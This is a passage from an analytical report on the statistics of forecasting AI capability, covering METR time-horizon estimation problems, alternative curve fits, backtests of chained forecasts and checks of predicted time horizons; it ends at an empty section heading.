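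The much longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also make time horizons harder to interpret. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people, while a month of software work can usually be divided. An AI that can reliably finish 80-hour tasks, divide up a project and keep good records might therefore finish projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. Even so, the possibility makes it difficult to interpret the difference between time horizons of 100 and 1,000 hours. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

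### How the curve's slope moves the horizon

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code contained a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The penalty made every success curve a little too shallow. The effect on the time horizon depends on where the AI's data lie.

Suppose a strong AI has log-odds of success of 1.5 on one-hour tasks. If the log-odds fall by 0.45 with each doubling of task length, they reach zero (a 50% chance of success) after 3.33 doublings, so the time horizon is about 10 hours. If they fall by 0.40, the time horizon is about 13.5 hours, so an 11% flatter slope lengthens it by a third. Most tasks are longer than a weak AI's time horizon, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter length. By flattening the curves, the mistake therefore lengthened time horizons at the top of the range and tended to shorten them at the bottom. Correcting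 it cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and changed those of earlier models less.

Barry found that failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. The logistic curve implies that a strong AI almost never fails a one-minute task, but AIs sometimes do. A failure with a predicted chance of 0.1% counts about ten times as much in the fit as one with a predicted chance of 50%, so the fitted curve becomes shallower. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

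Barry then tried about a dozen other fits, including curves with thicker tails, a curve that never rises above 99.5%, and several smoothers that assume no particular shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% time horizons by a factor of about 2. Most of the 50% figures were lower than METR's, but all were inside its interval.

Barry compared the fits by repeatedly leaving out one task family and predicting each AI's results on it. A logistic curve with a single slope for all AIs predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each AI adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures. With a single slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of roughly 8.4 hours, so the 12-hour figure is probably too high.

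The choice of tasks affected the estimate more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and some analysts would leave out public tasks because developers might have trained on them. Dropping these tasks changes the 50% time horizon by 5–10% for most AIs, but reduces it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The model also scored high on similar optimisation problems. Barry concluded that a few tasks can change a time horizon a lot, even when nobody has done anything wrong.

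### Noise in the human times

All of these fits treat the human time for each task as exact, but Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of tasks. The gap is worst among the longest tasks, which matter most for frontier models. In a discussion of another reanalysis, a statistician who works with METR estimated that around five of the 30 longest tasks had human times.

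Barry estimated the noise in task-length measurements using tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, taken as the geometric mean of the successful times, and about 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of 4. Averaging two successful attempts narrows the 80% range to about a factor of 2.

Noise in the task-length estimates biases the time horizon as well as making it less certain. Task length is the input to the success curve, so this noise flattens the curve through regression dilution, and a flatter curve lengthens the 50% time horizon of a strong AI. The tasks with the longest recorded times are also disproportionately those whose times were overestimated. As a first, crude correction, Barry capped every task at eight hours. This lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by 10–15%, but some stayed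 above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks cannot explain horizons that long.

The more ambitious correction was SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. It measures what happens when the noise gets worse and uses that to infer what would happen if the noise disappeared. Barry proceeded as follows:

1. Estimate the noise already in each task length. For a task with n successful human attempts, Barry gave the natural logarithm of the length an error variance of 0.78²/n. For a task with only an expert's estimate, the variance was 1.05².
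2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ. At λ = 1 the added variance equals the variance already there. Create 200 copies of the data, multiply every task length by a random error of that size, and fit the success curve to each copy.
3. Repeat for other values of λ, and fit a curve of the form e^(βλ) to the ratio between the time horizon with added noise and the original one.
4. Extend the curve to λ = −1, the point at which the added variance would exactly cancel the existing variance. The corrected time horizon is the original multiplied by e^(−β).

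For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the time horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6, a fall of 36%. On the fitted curve, adding one dose of noise lengthens the time horizon by a factor of about 1.57, and removing one shortens it by the same factor. Barry repeated the calculation with other curves and with private tasks alone. The table gives the 50% time horizon in hours. The unadjusted values in the lower three rows are calculated from the adjusted values and the percentage changes Barry reports.

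| Success curve | All tasks | All tasks, SIMEX | Private tasks | Private tasks, SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, a slope for each AI | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, one slope for all AIs | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

With all tasks included, the four curves disagree by up to 3.6 hours before the correction and by about one hour after it. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how noise in the task lengths affects each curve. Barry nevertheless warns against anchoring on these numbers. Across the 200 copies at λ = 1, the 95% range of effects ran from no change to a 150% increase. Reversing effects of that size would put the corrected time horizon between 4.8 and 12 hours. SIMEX also must extrapolate to a noise level with no data, and its result depends on the noise estimate from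 step 1.

Barry found little effect on 50% time horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. So if the correction is right, it lowers the most recent part of METR's trend and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

Other problems with the human times make the time horizons too low. METR averages only successful attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, but METR discards it because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, which raised time horizons by 28–47%. Applying both this increase and Barry's 36% reduction would leave Claude Opus 4.6 at 82–94% of its original time horizon. This estimate is rough because the two analyses handle the human data differently, but it shows that the net direction of the error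 is unclear.

ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the AIs' time horizons. If the errors are independent from task to task, they partly cancel, and the intervals widen by only 14%. An error shared by all the tasks would not cancel, and one as large as the typical difference between two people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is plausible. Kwa expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than METR's testers, and notes that averaging the human times arithmetically instead of geometrically would lengthen them by about 25%.

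### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their fullest model estimates each task's difficulty for AIs from which AIs solved it, and relates that difficulty to human time with a curve that can rise at different rates but cannot fall. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a human 30 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3.

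A small gain in ability can therefore move an AI's time horizon across most of the flat region. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their two models by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the remaining fifth. Both scored better than the single-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. The improvement came mainly from AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves almost coincide. The flat region therefore has little effect on the latest time horizons, but it distorts the earlier part of the trend, which forecasters need to estimate the slope.

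The same model also gives each AI a single ability score, whose units don't involve human times. After a linear rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published time horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than the model's own time horizons do. METR's published figures thus behave more like ability scores written in hours than like literal task lengths. The ECI is also an ability score, estimated by similar methods, so a straight link from ECI to METR's published figures is plausible even across the flat region. A link to the recomputed time horizons would need a steep section between 2 and 30 minutes.

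The relation may not stay straight past 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian sketch a hypothetical curve that bends again among tasks longer than a day, and point out that checks on the linear model would not detect such a bend.

### Time horizons at 80%

Kwa describes the 80% time horizon as something of an afterthought in the original work. METR fits two numbers per AI, a level and a slope, so the 80% time horizon is not an independent measurement. Getting better at very long tasks can flatten an AI's curve and so shorten its 80% time horizon. Barry's alternative curves lengthened the 80% time horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

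Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% time horizons should be far lower because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. In Moss's fit, one standard deviation of extra difficulty is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times longer. An AI may have an 80% chance of completing a typical ten-minute task but a much lower average chance across all ten-minute tasks, because the hard ones reduce the average more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss calculated one of 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task.

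METR staff replied that they fit their curve to the results of all tasks at each length, easy and hard, so it already comes close to the average Moss wanted. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% time horizons about twice METR's. Part of the disagreement arises because Moss included tasks that no human had timed, so errors in the expert estimates look like differences in difficulty. The disputed 80% time horizons differ by more than a factor of ten, and this uncertainty carries over into any chained forecast of them.

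### Growth curves that fit equally well

Moss also tested whether METR's data can identify the shape of the trend, using a model that estimates task difficulty, AI ability and growth over time together. Four shapes fitted about equally well: a straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon (exponential growth), a quadratic curve, a power law, and a curve that levels off. The table shows when the 50% time horizon would reach one month and 125 years of work under each shape. The 125-year threshold comes from a version of the AI Futures Project's forecast.

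| Growth curve | One month: mean and 95% interval | 125 years: mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either threshold. The exponential and quadratic curves reach the 125-year threshold at mean dates 31 months apart, and the 95% interval for the exponential curve is 28 months wide. An interval computed from one curve therefore leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of curve, which is about as large as the uncertainty it includes.

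METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, and exponential growth fitted much better than a constant yearly gain in hours or a hyperbola. A commenter from METR told Moss that the other shapes would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. Moss refitted them with all of METR's models, and they still fitted about equally well. The dispute matters a great deal for long forecasts because, as Kwa points out, changing only the parameter that controls how fast growth accelerates in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

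### Why the trend is steadier than the levels

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, including those that changed the time horizons by a factor of more than two. Multiplying every time horizon by 2.3 adds 1.2 doublings to each one, so the fitted line moves up but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same.

Errors in individual time horizons change the slope of the trend line, but a long record limits how much. Kwa gives the example of GPT-2, whose time horizon could be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. A line drawn straight from GPT-2, released in February 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gives a doubling time of 5.4 months if GPT-2 is at 0.5 seconds and 6.5 months if it is at 3 seconds. The sixfold difference in one endpoint changes the doubling time by about a fifth, and including the models in between reduces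 its effect further.

Errors that grow with task length can bias the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test, long tasks would look too short and growth too slow. Barry's concern is that the lengths of long tasks are overestimated, which would make growth look too fast. Kwa credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, with observing that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

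Such an error matters much more over a short period. Barry's SIMEX correction lowers the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.65 doublings. If that model is the last point in a record covering 12 doublings, the correction removes about 5% of the growth. At the recent pace Moss estimated, one doubling every 4.3 months, six months of progress is only 1.4 doublings, and the same correction removes nearly half of it.

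The steadiness of the doubling time also depends on METR's definition of the time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. That measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% time horizon over the same period. This horizon is the task length at which the success curves of the AI and the humans cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a slight change in either moves the crossing a long way. Its author acknowledged in the discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* that if well-motivated humans could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a time horizon of only 35.9 minutes on this measure.

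### What this means for the link to time horizon

A direct forecast of time horizon from release date can use METR's whole record since 2019. The link from ECI to time horizon is often fitted to a much shorter record, because a forecaster needs models with both measurements and may prefer recent ones. The fit relies on the measured levels of individual models, so it loses much of the protection against measurement error that a long trend provides.

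The effect of a measurement error on the forecast depends on how the error varies across models. An error shared by all the time horizons changes the link's intercept. This doesn't matter for forecasting the number METR will publish, which will contain the same error, but it does matter for forecasting how much human work an AI can do. Independent errors make the link's slope less certain. Errors concentrated in the strongest models are the most harmful, because the forecast extrapolates from that end of the line.

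Suppose four models have ECI scores of 140, 145, 150 and 155, and each model's true time horizon is twice the previous model's. The true slope is 0.2 doublings per point. If METR overstates only the last time horizon, by 0.65 doublings, the fitted slope becomes 0.239, and the forecast for a model at 170 is 2.1 times the true value. With ten models spaced evenly from 110 to 155 and the same error in the last one, the fitted slope is 0.207 and the forecast is only 1.3 times the true value.

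Adding older models reduces the influence of one bad measurement, but it also extends the link through the GPT-4 era, where human time and difficulty diverge. That may not matter much for METR's published time horizons, because they follow the ability scores so closely. If the time horizons were recomputed along Nguyen and Fithian's lines, the steep section would make a straight link steeper, and the forecast for new models would again be too long.

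## Backtests that compare chained and direct forecasts

The most direct test of chaining is to make chained and direct forecasts of the same scores, using only data from before those scores existed, and compare the errors. Early studies of AI benchmarks did only part of this. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted a single link from training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The link predicted average performance across tasks but not performance on individual tasks. Owen also found scores especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the S-curve.

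Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) identified a variable that could serve as the intermediate step in a chained forecast. It is the first principal component of models' benchmark scores, meaning the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, and it accounts for about 80% of the variation in those scores. A forecaster can use it to predict a model's score on another benchmark, but only after someone has tested that model or its close relatives. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction by forecasting the component itself, then backtested the resulting chains against direct forecasts.

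### The design of the backtest

Pimpale and colleagues tested two direct methods and four chains for forecasting benchmark scores. The direct methods predict a score from release date or from training compute. The chains start from either input and pass through Elo ratings or PC-1, their version of the first principal component. The data cover 38 language models from March 2023 to September 2024 and six benchmarks, including tests of instruction-following, competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

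The backtest uses an expanding window:

1. Sort the models by release date and divide them into four groups of nearly equal size.
2. Fit each method to the first group and predict the second. Then fit to the first two groups and predict the third, and finally fit to the first three and predict the fourth.
3. For a chain, draw a straight line from the input to the intermediate measure, using only frontier models. Then fit an S-curve from the intermediate measure to the benchmark score, using every model in the fitting data. For a direct method, fit an S-curve from the input to the score, using only frontier models.
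4. Compare predictions with actual scores, again for frontier models only.

In this study, a model is on the frontier if no earlier model scores higher or, when the input is compute, if no model with less compute scores higher. Pimpale and colleagues also adjust the compute figures, because developers often train small models on far more data than would be efficient to make them cheap to run. The adjusted figure is the least compute that should have produced the same training result.

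The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Scores run from 0 to 1, so 0.125 is a typical error of 12.5 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

When the forecast starts from release date, chaining through PC-1 reduces the error by about a third relative to the direct forecast, and chaining through Elo reduces it by about a quarter. When the forecast starts from compute, chaining through PC-1 reduces the error by 12%, but chaining through Elo increases it by 66%.

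The theory of chaining predicts the gains from release date when the second link has more data than a direct fit. A direct method can use only frontier models. For MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, five models in the first group are on the frontier by release date, so the direct S-curve has five points, while the S-curve in the chain uses the whole group.

### Why Elo helped one chain and ruined another

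All four first links, from date or compute to Elo or PC-1, have an R² above 0.91, so the quality of the fits doesn't predict the difference in error. The link from Elo to benchmark scores doesn't explain it either. When Pimpale and colleagues gave that link the models' actual Elo ratings, its error across all models was 0.080, compared with 0.068 for PC-1. Both Elo chains use the same second link, so the difference between their errors of 0.095 and 0.197 must come from the line between compute and Elo, or from the different models that count as the frontier when the input is compute.

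Small recent models are one likely cause. Google's Gemma 2 2B, from mid-2024, is on the compute frontier because it did well for its size, but it is not on the date frontier because larger models had already beaten it. Its Elo of 1140 is higher than the 1111 of Yi-34B-Chat, a late-2023 model 17 times its size, but it scored only 25% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 41% for Yi-34B-Chat. For models like this, Elo is a poor guide to benchmark scores. PC-1 avoids much of the problem because it is calculated from benchmark scores.

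A single outlier may also have made the forecast worse. Dolly, a 2023 model from Databricks, has an Elo of 822, while the other 37 models lie between 988 and 1259. When the input is release date, the frontier rule excludes Dolly because the data include an earlier model with a higher rating. When the input is compute, the rule keeps Dolly because it used the least compute in the first group. A line through that group's five frontier models rises by about 172 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 77 without Dolly.

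Extending the two lines to the compute of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, gives ratings of about 1,330 and 1,190, compared with an actual rating of 1,206. Dolly's influence would have ended in the next round, when the fitting data gained a model trained with less compute that had a higher rating. But one bad round out of three can account for most of an average of squared errors.

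### About 17 test points

The frontier rule leaves few models to test. Nine models are on the MMLU-Pro frontier by release date. Five of them are in the first group, which the backtest uses only for fitting, so the error for this benchmark is calculated from only four predictions. For MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, there is at most one prediction, because no later model beat the score of a DeepSeek model from January 2024.

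Across all six benchmarks there are about 17 test points, leaving aside ties in the rounded scores, and two models (Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B) account for eight of them. If the 17 errors were independent, the root-mean-square error calculated from them would be uncertain by about 17%. They are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 14% difference between chaining from release date through PC-1 and through Elo could easily be chance. Either chain's advantage over the direct forecast is larger, but still weak evidence. The winner's advantage is also a little overstated, because choosing the best of six methods on one set of test data favours whichever was luckiest.

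The forecasts also reach only two or three months ahead, so a wrong slope has little time to cause a large error, unlike in the illustrative two-year forecast. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. The data end in September 2024, before developers had widely adopted reasoning models, so the backtest doesn't test any method across a change in how developers train models.

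### What happened to the forecasts for 2026

In the same paper, published in February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from open-source software), Cybench (computer-security exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, on which a score of 1 matches the experts' baseline). They used the chain from release date to Elo to benchmark score, although PC-1 had done better in the backtest. They chose it because developers no longer publish the compute of most frontier models, while nearly every public frontier model has an Elo rating.

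The setup used to run a model on these benchmarks affects its score as much as years of progress might. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent setup and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a low forecast from their own simple runs and a high forecast that added the best published results. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the low forecast was 54% and the high forecast was 87%. The high forecast reached 90% almost two years before the low one.

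The table compares the high forecasts with later results. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues made only one forecast, from METR's scores for eight models.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date of a high score, with 95% interval | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 90% around March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | 81% in November 2025 |
| Cybench | 66% | 90% around December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | 82% in November 2025 |
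| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.0 around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | Above 1 by January 2026 |

The SWE-bench forecast was somewhat too high. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at 75% in August 2025, and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The other two forecasts were too low. According to a January 2026 post on Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 Cybench tasks that Anthropic had reimplemented (the full benchmark has 40), and the best AIs were already scoring above 1, the experts' baseline, on RE-Bench. They passed that baseline about a year before the central forecast, near the early end of the forecast's interval, which was almost eight years long.

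All three forecasts use the same line from release date to Elo. A higher Elo raises every predicted score, so if that line had been the main problem, all three would have missed in the same direction. The SWE-bench forecast was about 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast 16 points too low, so at least part of the error came from the second links, from Elo to benchmark score. Those links depend on agent setups that developers keep improving. Pimpale and colleagues suspected in advance that the Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts were conservative because less effort had gone into raising scores on those benchmarks.

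By the time the SWE-bench forecast came due, the benchmark's reliability was in doubt. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 after finding faulty tests in many of the problems its models kept failing, and signs that models had seen solutions during training. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, so neither an 81% nor a later 90% would be a clean test of the forecast. RE-Bench averages can mislead for a different reason. A model can average above 1 by scoring very high on a few problems, even if it often fails on most of them, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in METR's pass-or-fail data.

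### A trend fitted just before reasoning models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the ECI and backtested its trend over time. The researchers fitted a straight line to the models that had set capability records by the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. They deliberately chose that date as the worst possible time to make the forecast. The line was slightly too low. Every model that later raised the record, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a reasoning model.

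The paper measures capability on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, with progress rising from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 after. Under the paper's conversion to time horizon, a forecast only 0.2 units too low, roughly the spread among the ten best models at the time, gives a time horizon too short by a factor of 2.1.

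Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect such a change, using simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two or three months if all the models sped up. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. A forecaster who switched to a steeper trend at every alarm would often replace a good first link with a worse one.

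### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

Direct forecasts face the same choice between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra chose a higher median because recent growth might have been faster.

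Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. That is an increase of 1.3 doublings, compared with about 0.4 on the long-run trend. Some of the jump may be measurement error, since Barry's alternative fits put Claude Opus 4.6 closer to 8 hours. Cotra still judged the forecast much too conservative, partly because agents had also completed some very precisely specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months. In March, Cotra revised the guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

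Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, a human work week. METR had added longer tasks by then, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the January forecast. Taken at face value, it is at Cotra's original 80th percentile and well below the revised guess.

The same January post contains an ECI forecast, which can be used to calculate a chained forecast. Cotra expected the record to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, in line with its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. By Epoch's rule of thumb, 15 points are three doublings, so a chained forecast starting from 4 hours 49 minutes would have been about 39 hours. That is much closer to the November figure than the direct forecast of 24 hours.

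Chaining contributed little to this. The ECI growth rate comes only from the faster period after April 2024, while Cotra's estimate for time horizons relied mainly on the record since 2019. A direct forecast using the doubling time of about four months that METR had observed for 2024 and 2025 would also have given 39 hours. The two forecasts differed mostly because their trends covered different periods. The ECI forecast was also too low. The record reached 174 in November, 5 points above the forecast, and by the same rule those 5 points amount to another doubling.

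### Whether the errors lean one way

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

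Todd made formal forecasts for a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Three were within the stated intervals, and the other two were for much slower progress than occurred. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to be three hours by the end of 2026, but AIs reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track in October.

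Forecasters made the same kind of error in an earlier large tournament on existential risk. According to the review *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. Superforecasters were again further off than domain experts.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd had also misjudged the S-curve at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success, but it's easy to mistake it for the equivalent of a rise from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who makes this mistake when converting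 capability to benchmark scores will underestimate scores on every new, difficult benchmark, however good the capability forecast is. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In December 2024 Cotra predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and was too high on nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced about a week later that o3 had raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI progress speeds up sharply by 2027, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. For example, the scenario predicted a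 SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best was 75%. However, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that progress in agentic coding had been faster than its forecasters expected over the preceding three to five months.

Whether forecasts were too high or too low therefore depended largely on what the forecaster assumed about the trend. Forecasters who expected growth to fall back towards its pre-2024 rate were too low, and those who assumed a sharp further acceleration were too high. Many of the misses share one cause, the speed-up that began in 2024, so the forecasts are not dozens of independent tests.

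The variance formula for a chain assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low. A trend from the wrong period breaks that assumption, and averaging several forecasts that use the same trend doesn't remove the error. If the ECI grows 15 points a year, a forecaster uses 10, and each point adds 0.2 doublings, every time horizon derived from the trend will be one doubling too short after a year and two after two years. The forecaster could compute the prediction interval correctly from the residuals and the outcome could still fall outside it, because the residuals come from the years before the change.

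## Predictions of time horizon checked against later measurements

Some forecasters have published predictions of a named model's time horizon before METR measured it. These predictions test only the link from capability score to time horizon, because the model already has a score when the forecaster makes the prediction. Any error therefore comes from the score or its conversion.

Most of the conversions follow the method of Ho and colleagues. They took the models in METR's original data, about 26 of them, picked roughly 60% at random, and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon:

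time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is capability on the paper's scale. For GPT-5, with a C of 2.65, the formula gives a time horizon of 181 minutes, whereas METR had measured 137. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the ECI's scale, differ by 0.84 in C, so the formula implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points, close to Epoch's rule of thumb of five.

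On the 40% of models left out of the fit, the line had an R² of 0.85. If their time horizons had a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, the typical error was about one doubling. The test is also easier than forecasting because the split was random, so the models left out are scattered among those in the fit. Predicting a new record-setter means extending the line beyond all of them.

### Five predictions that can be checked

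The *Epoch Capabilities Index* documentation gives only Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Epoch AI's time horizon predictions for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 appear in news accounts. Dan (2025) lists all three in *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News*, and Mordi adds that the fit had an R² of 0.92. METR published its measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 five days after Dan's digest and its measurements of the other two models in February 2026, so all three predictions preceded the published measurements.

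In February 2026, another forecaster predicted the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), published on 7 April, cites that work and predicts the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched the same day. The consultant who fitted a line to Anthropic's internal index predicted the time horizons of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, then revised both predictions and added one for Claude Opus 4.8 in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*.

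The table compares the predicted 50% time horizons with METR's measurements, as they stood after METR corrected its method in March 2026.

| Model | Forecaster | Prediction | METR's measurement and 95% interval | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch AI | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours (2.3 to 6.5) | 0.4 too long |
| GPT-5.2 | Epoch AI | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours (3.2 to 14.4) | 0.7 too short |
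| Claude Opus 4.5 | Epoch AI | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.7) | 0.9 too short |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February forecaster | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 66) | 0.5 too short |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February forecaster | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours (3.2 to 14.3) | 0.5 too long |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Donahue | 16 hours | Above 16 hours, for an earlier version | Cannot be checked |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The consultant | 40.3 hours, then 33.8 | Above 16 hours, for an earlier version | Cannot be checked |
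| Claude Opus 4.7 | The consultant | 18.8 hours, then 15.4 | Not measured by May 2026 | Cannot be checked |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The consultant | 20.0 hours | Beyond the suite's 16-hour limit | Cannot be checked |

Only Donahue gave a numerical range, 14.5 to 21.5 hours. The range shows how much the prediction varied across 1,000 fits to random subsets of the data, so it doesn't account for errors in the index or in the shape of the curve. Epoch's chart had uncertainty bars, but the news accounts reported only the central figures.

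The five errors have a root-mean-square of 0.63 doublings, a factor of about 1.5. That is slightly more than the half-doubling residual assumed in the illustrative chain, and METR's measurement error could account for much of it. Five errors are too few to estimate the typical error precisely. Even if they were independent and normally distributed, they would be compatible with a typical error anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3 doublings, and they are not independent, because three come from one fit and two from another.

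Four of the five predictions fall inside METR's intervals, and the fifth, for Claude Opus 4.5, is just below its interval. This is weak evidence for the method, because the intervals extend about a factor of two or more in each direction.

### Why the December predictions missed

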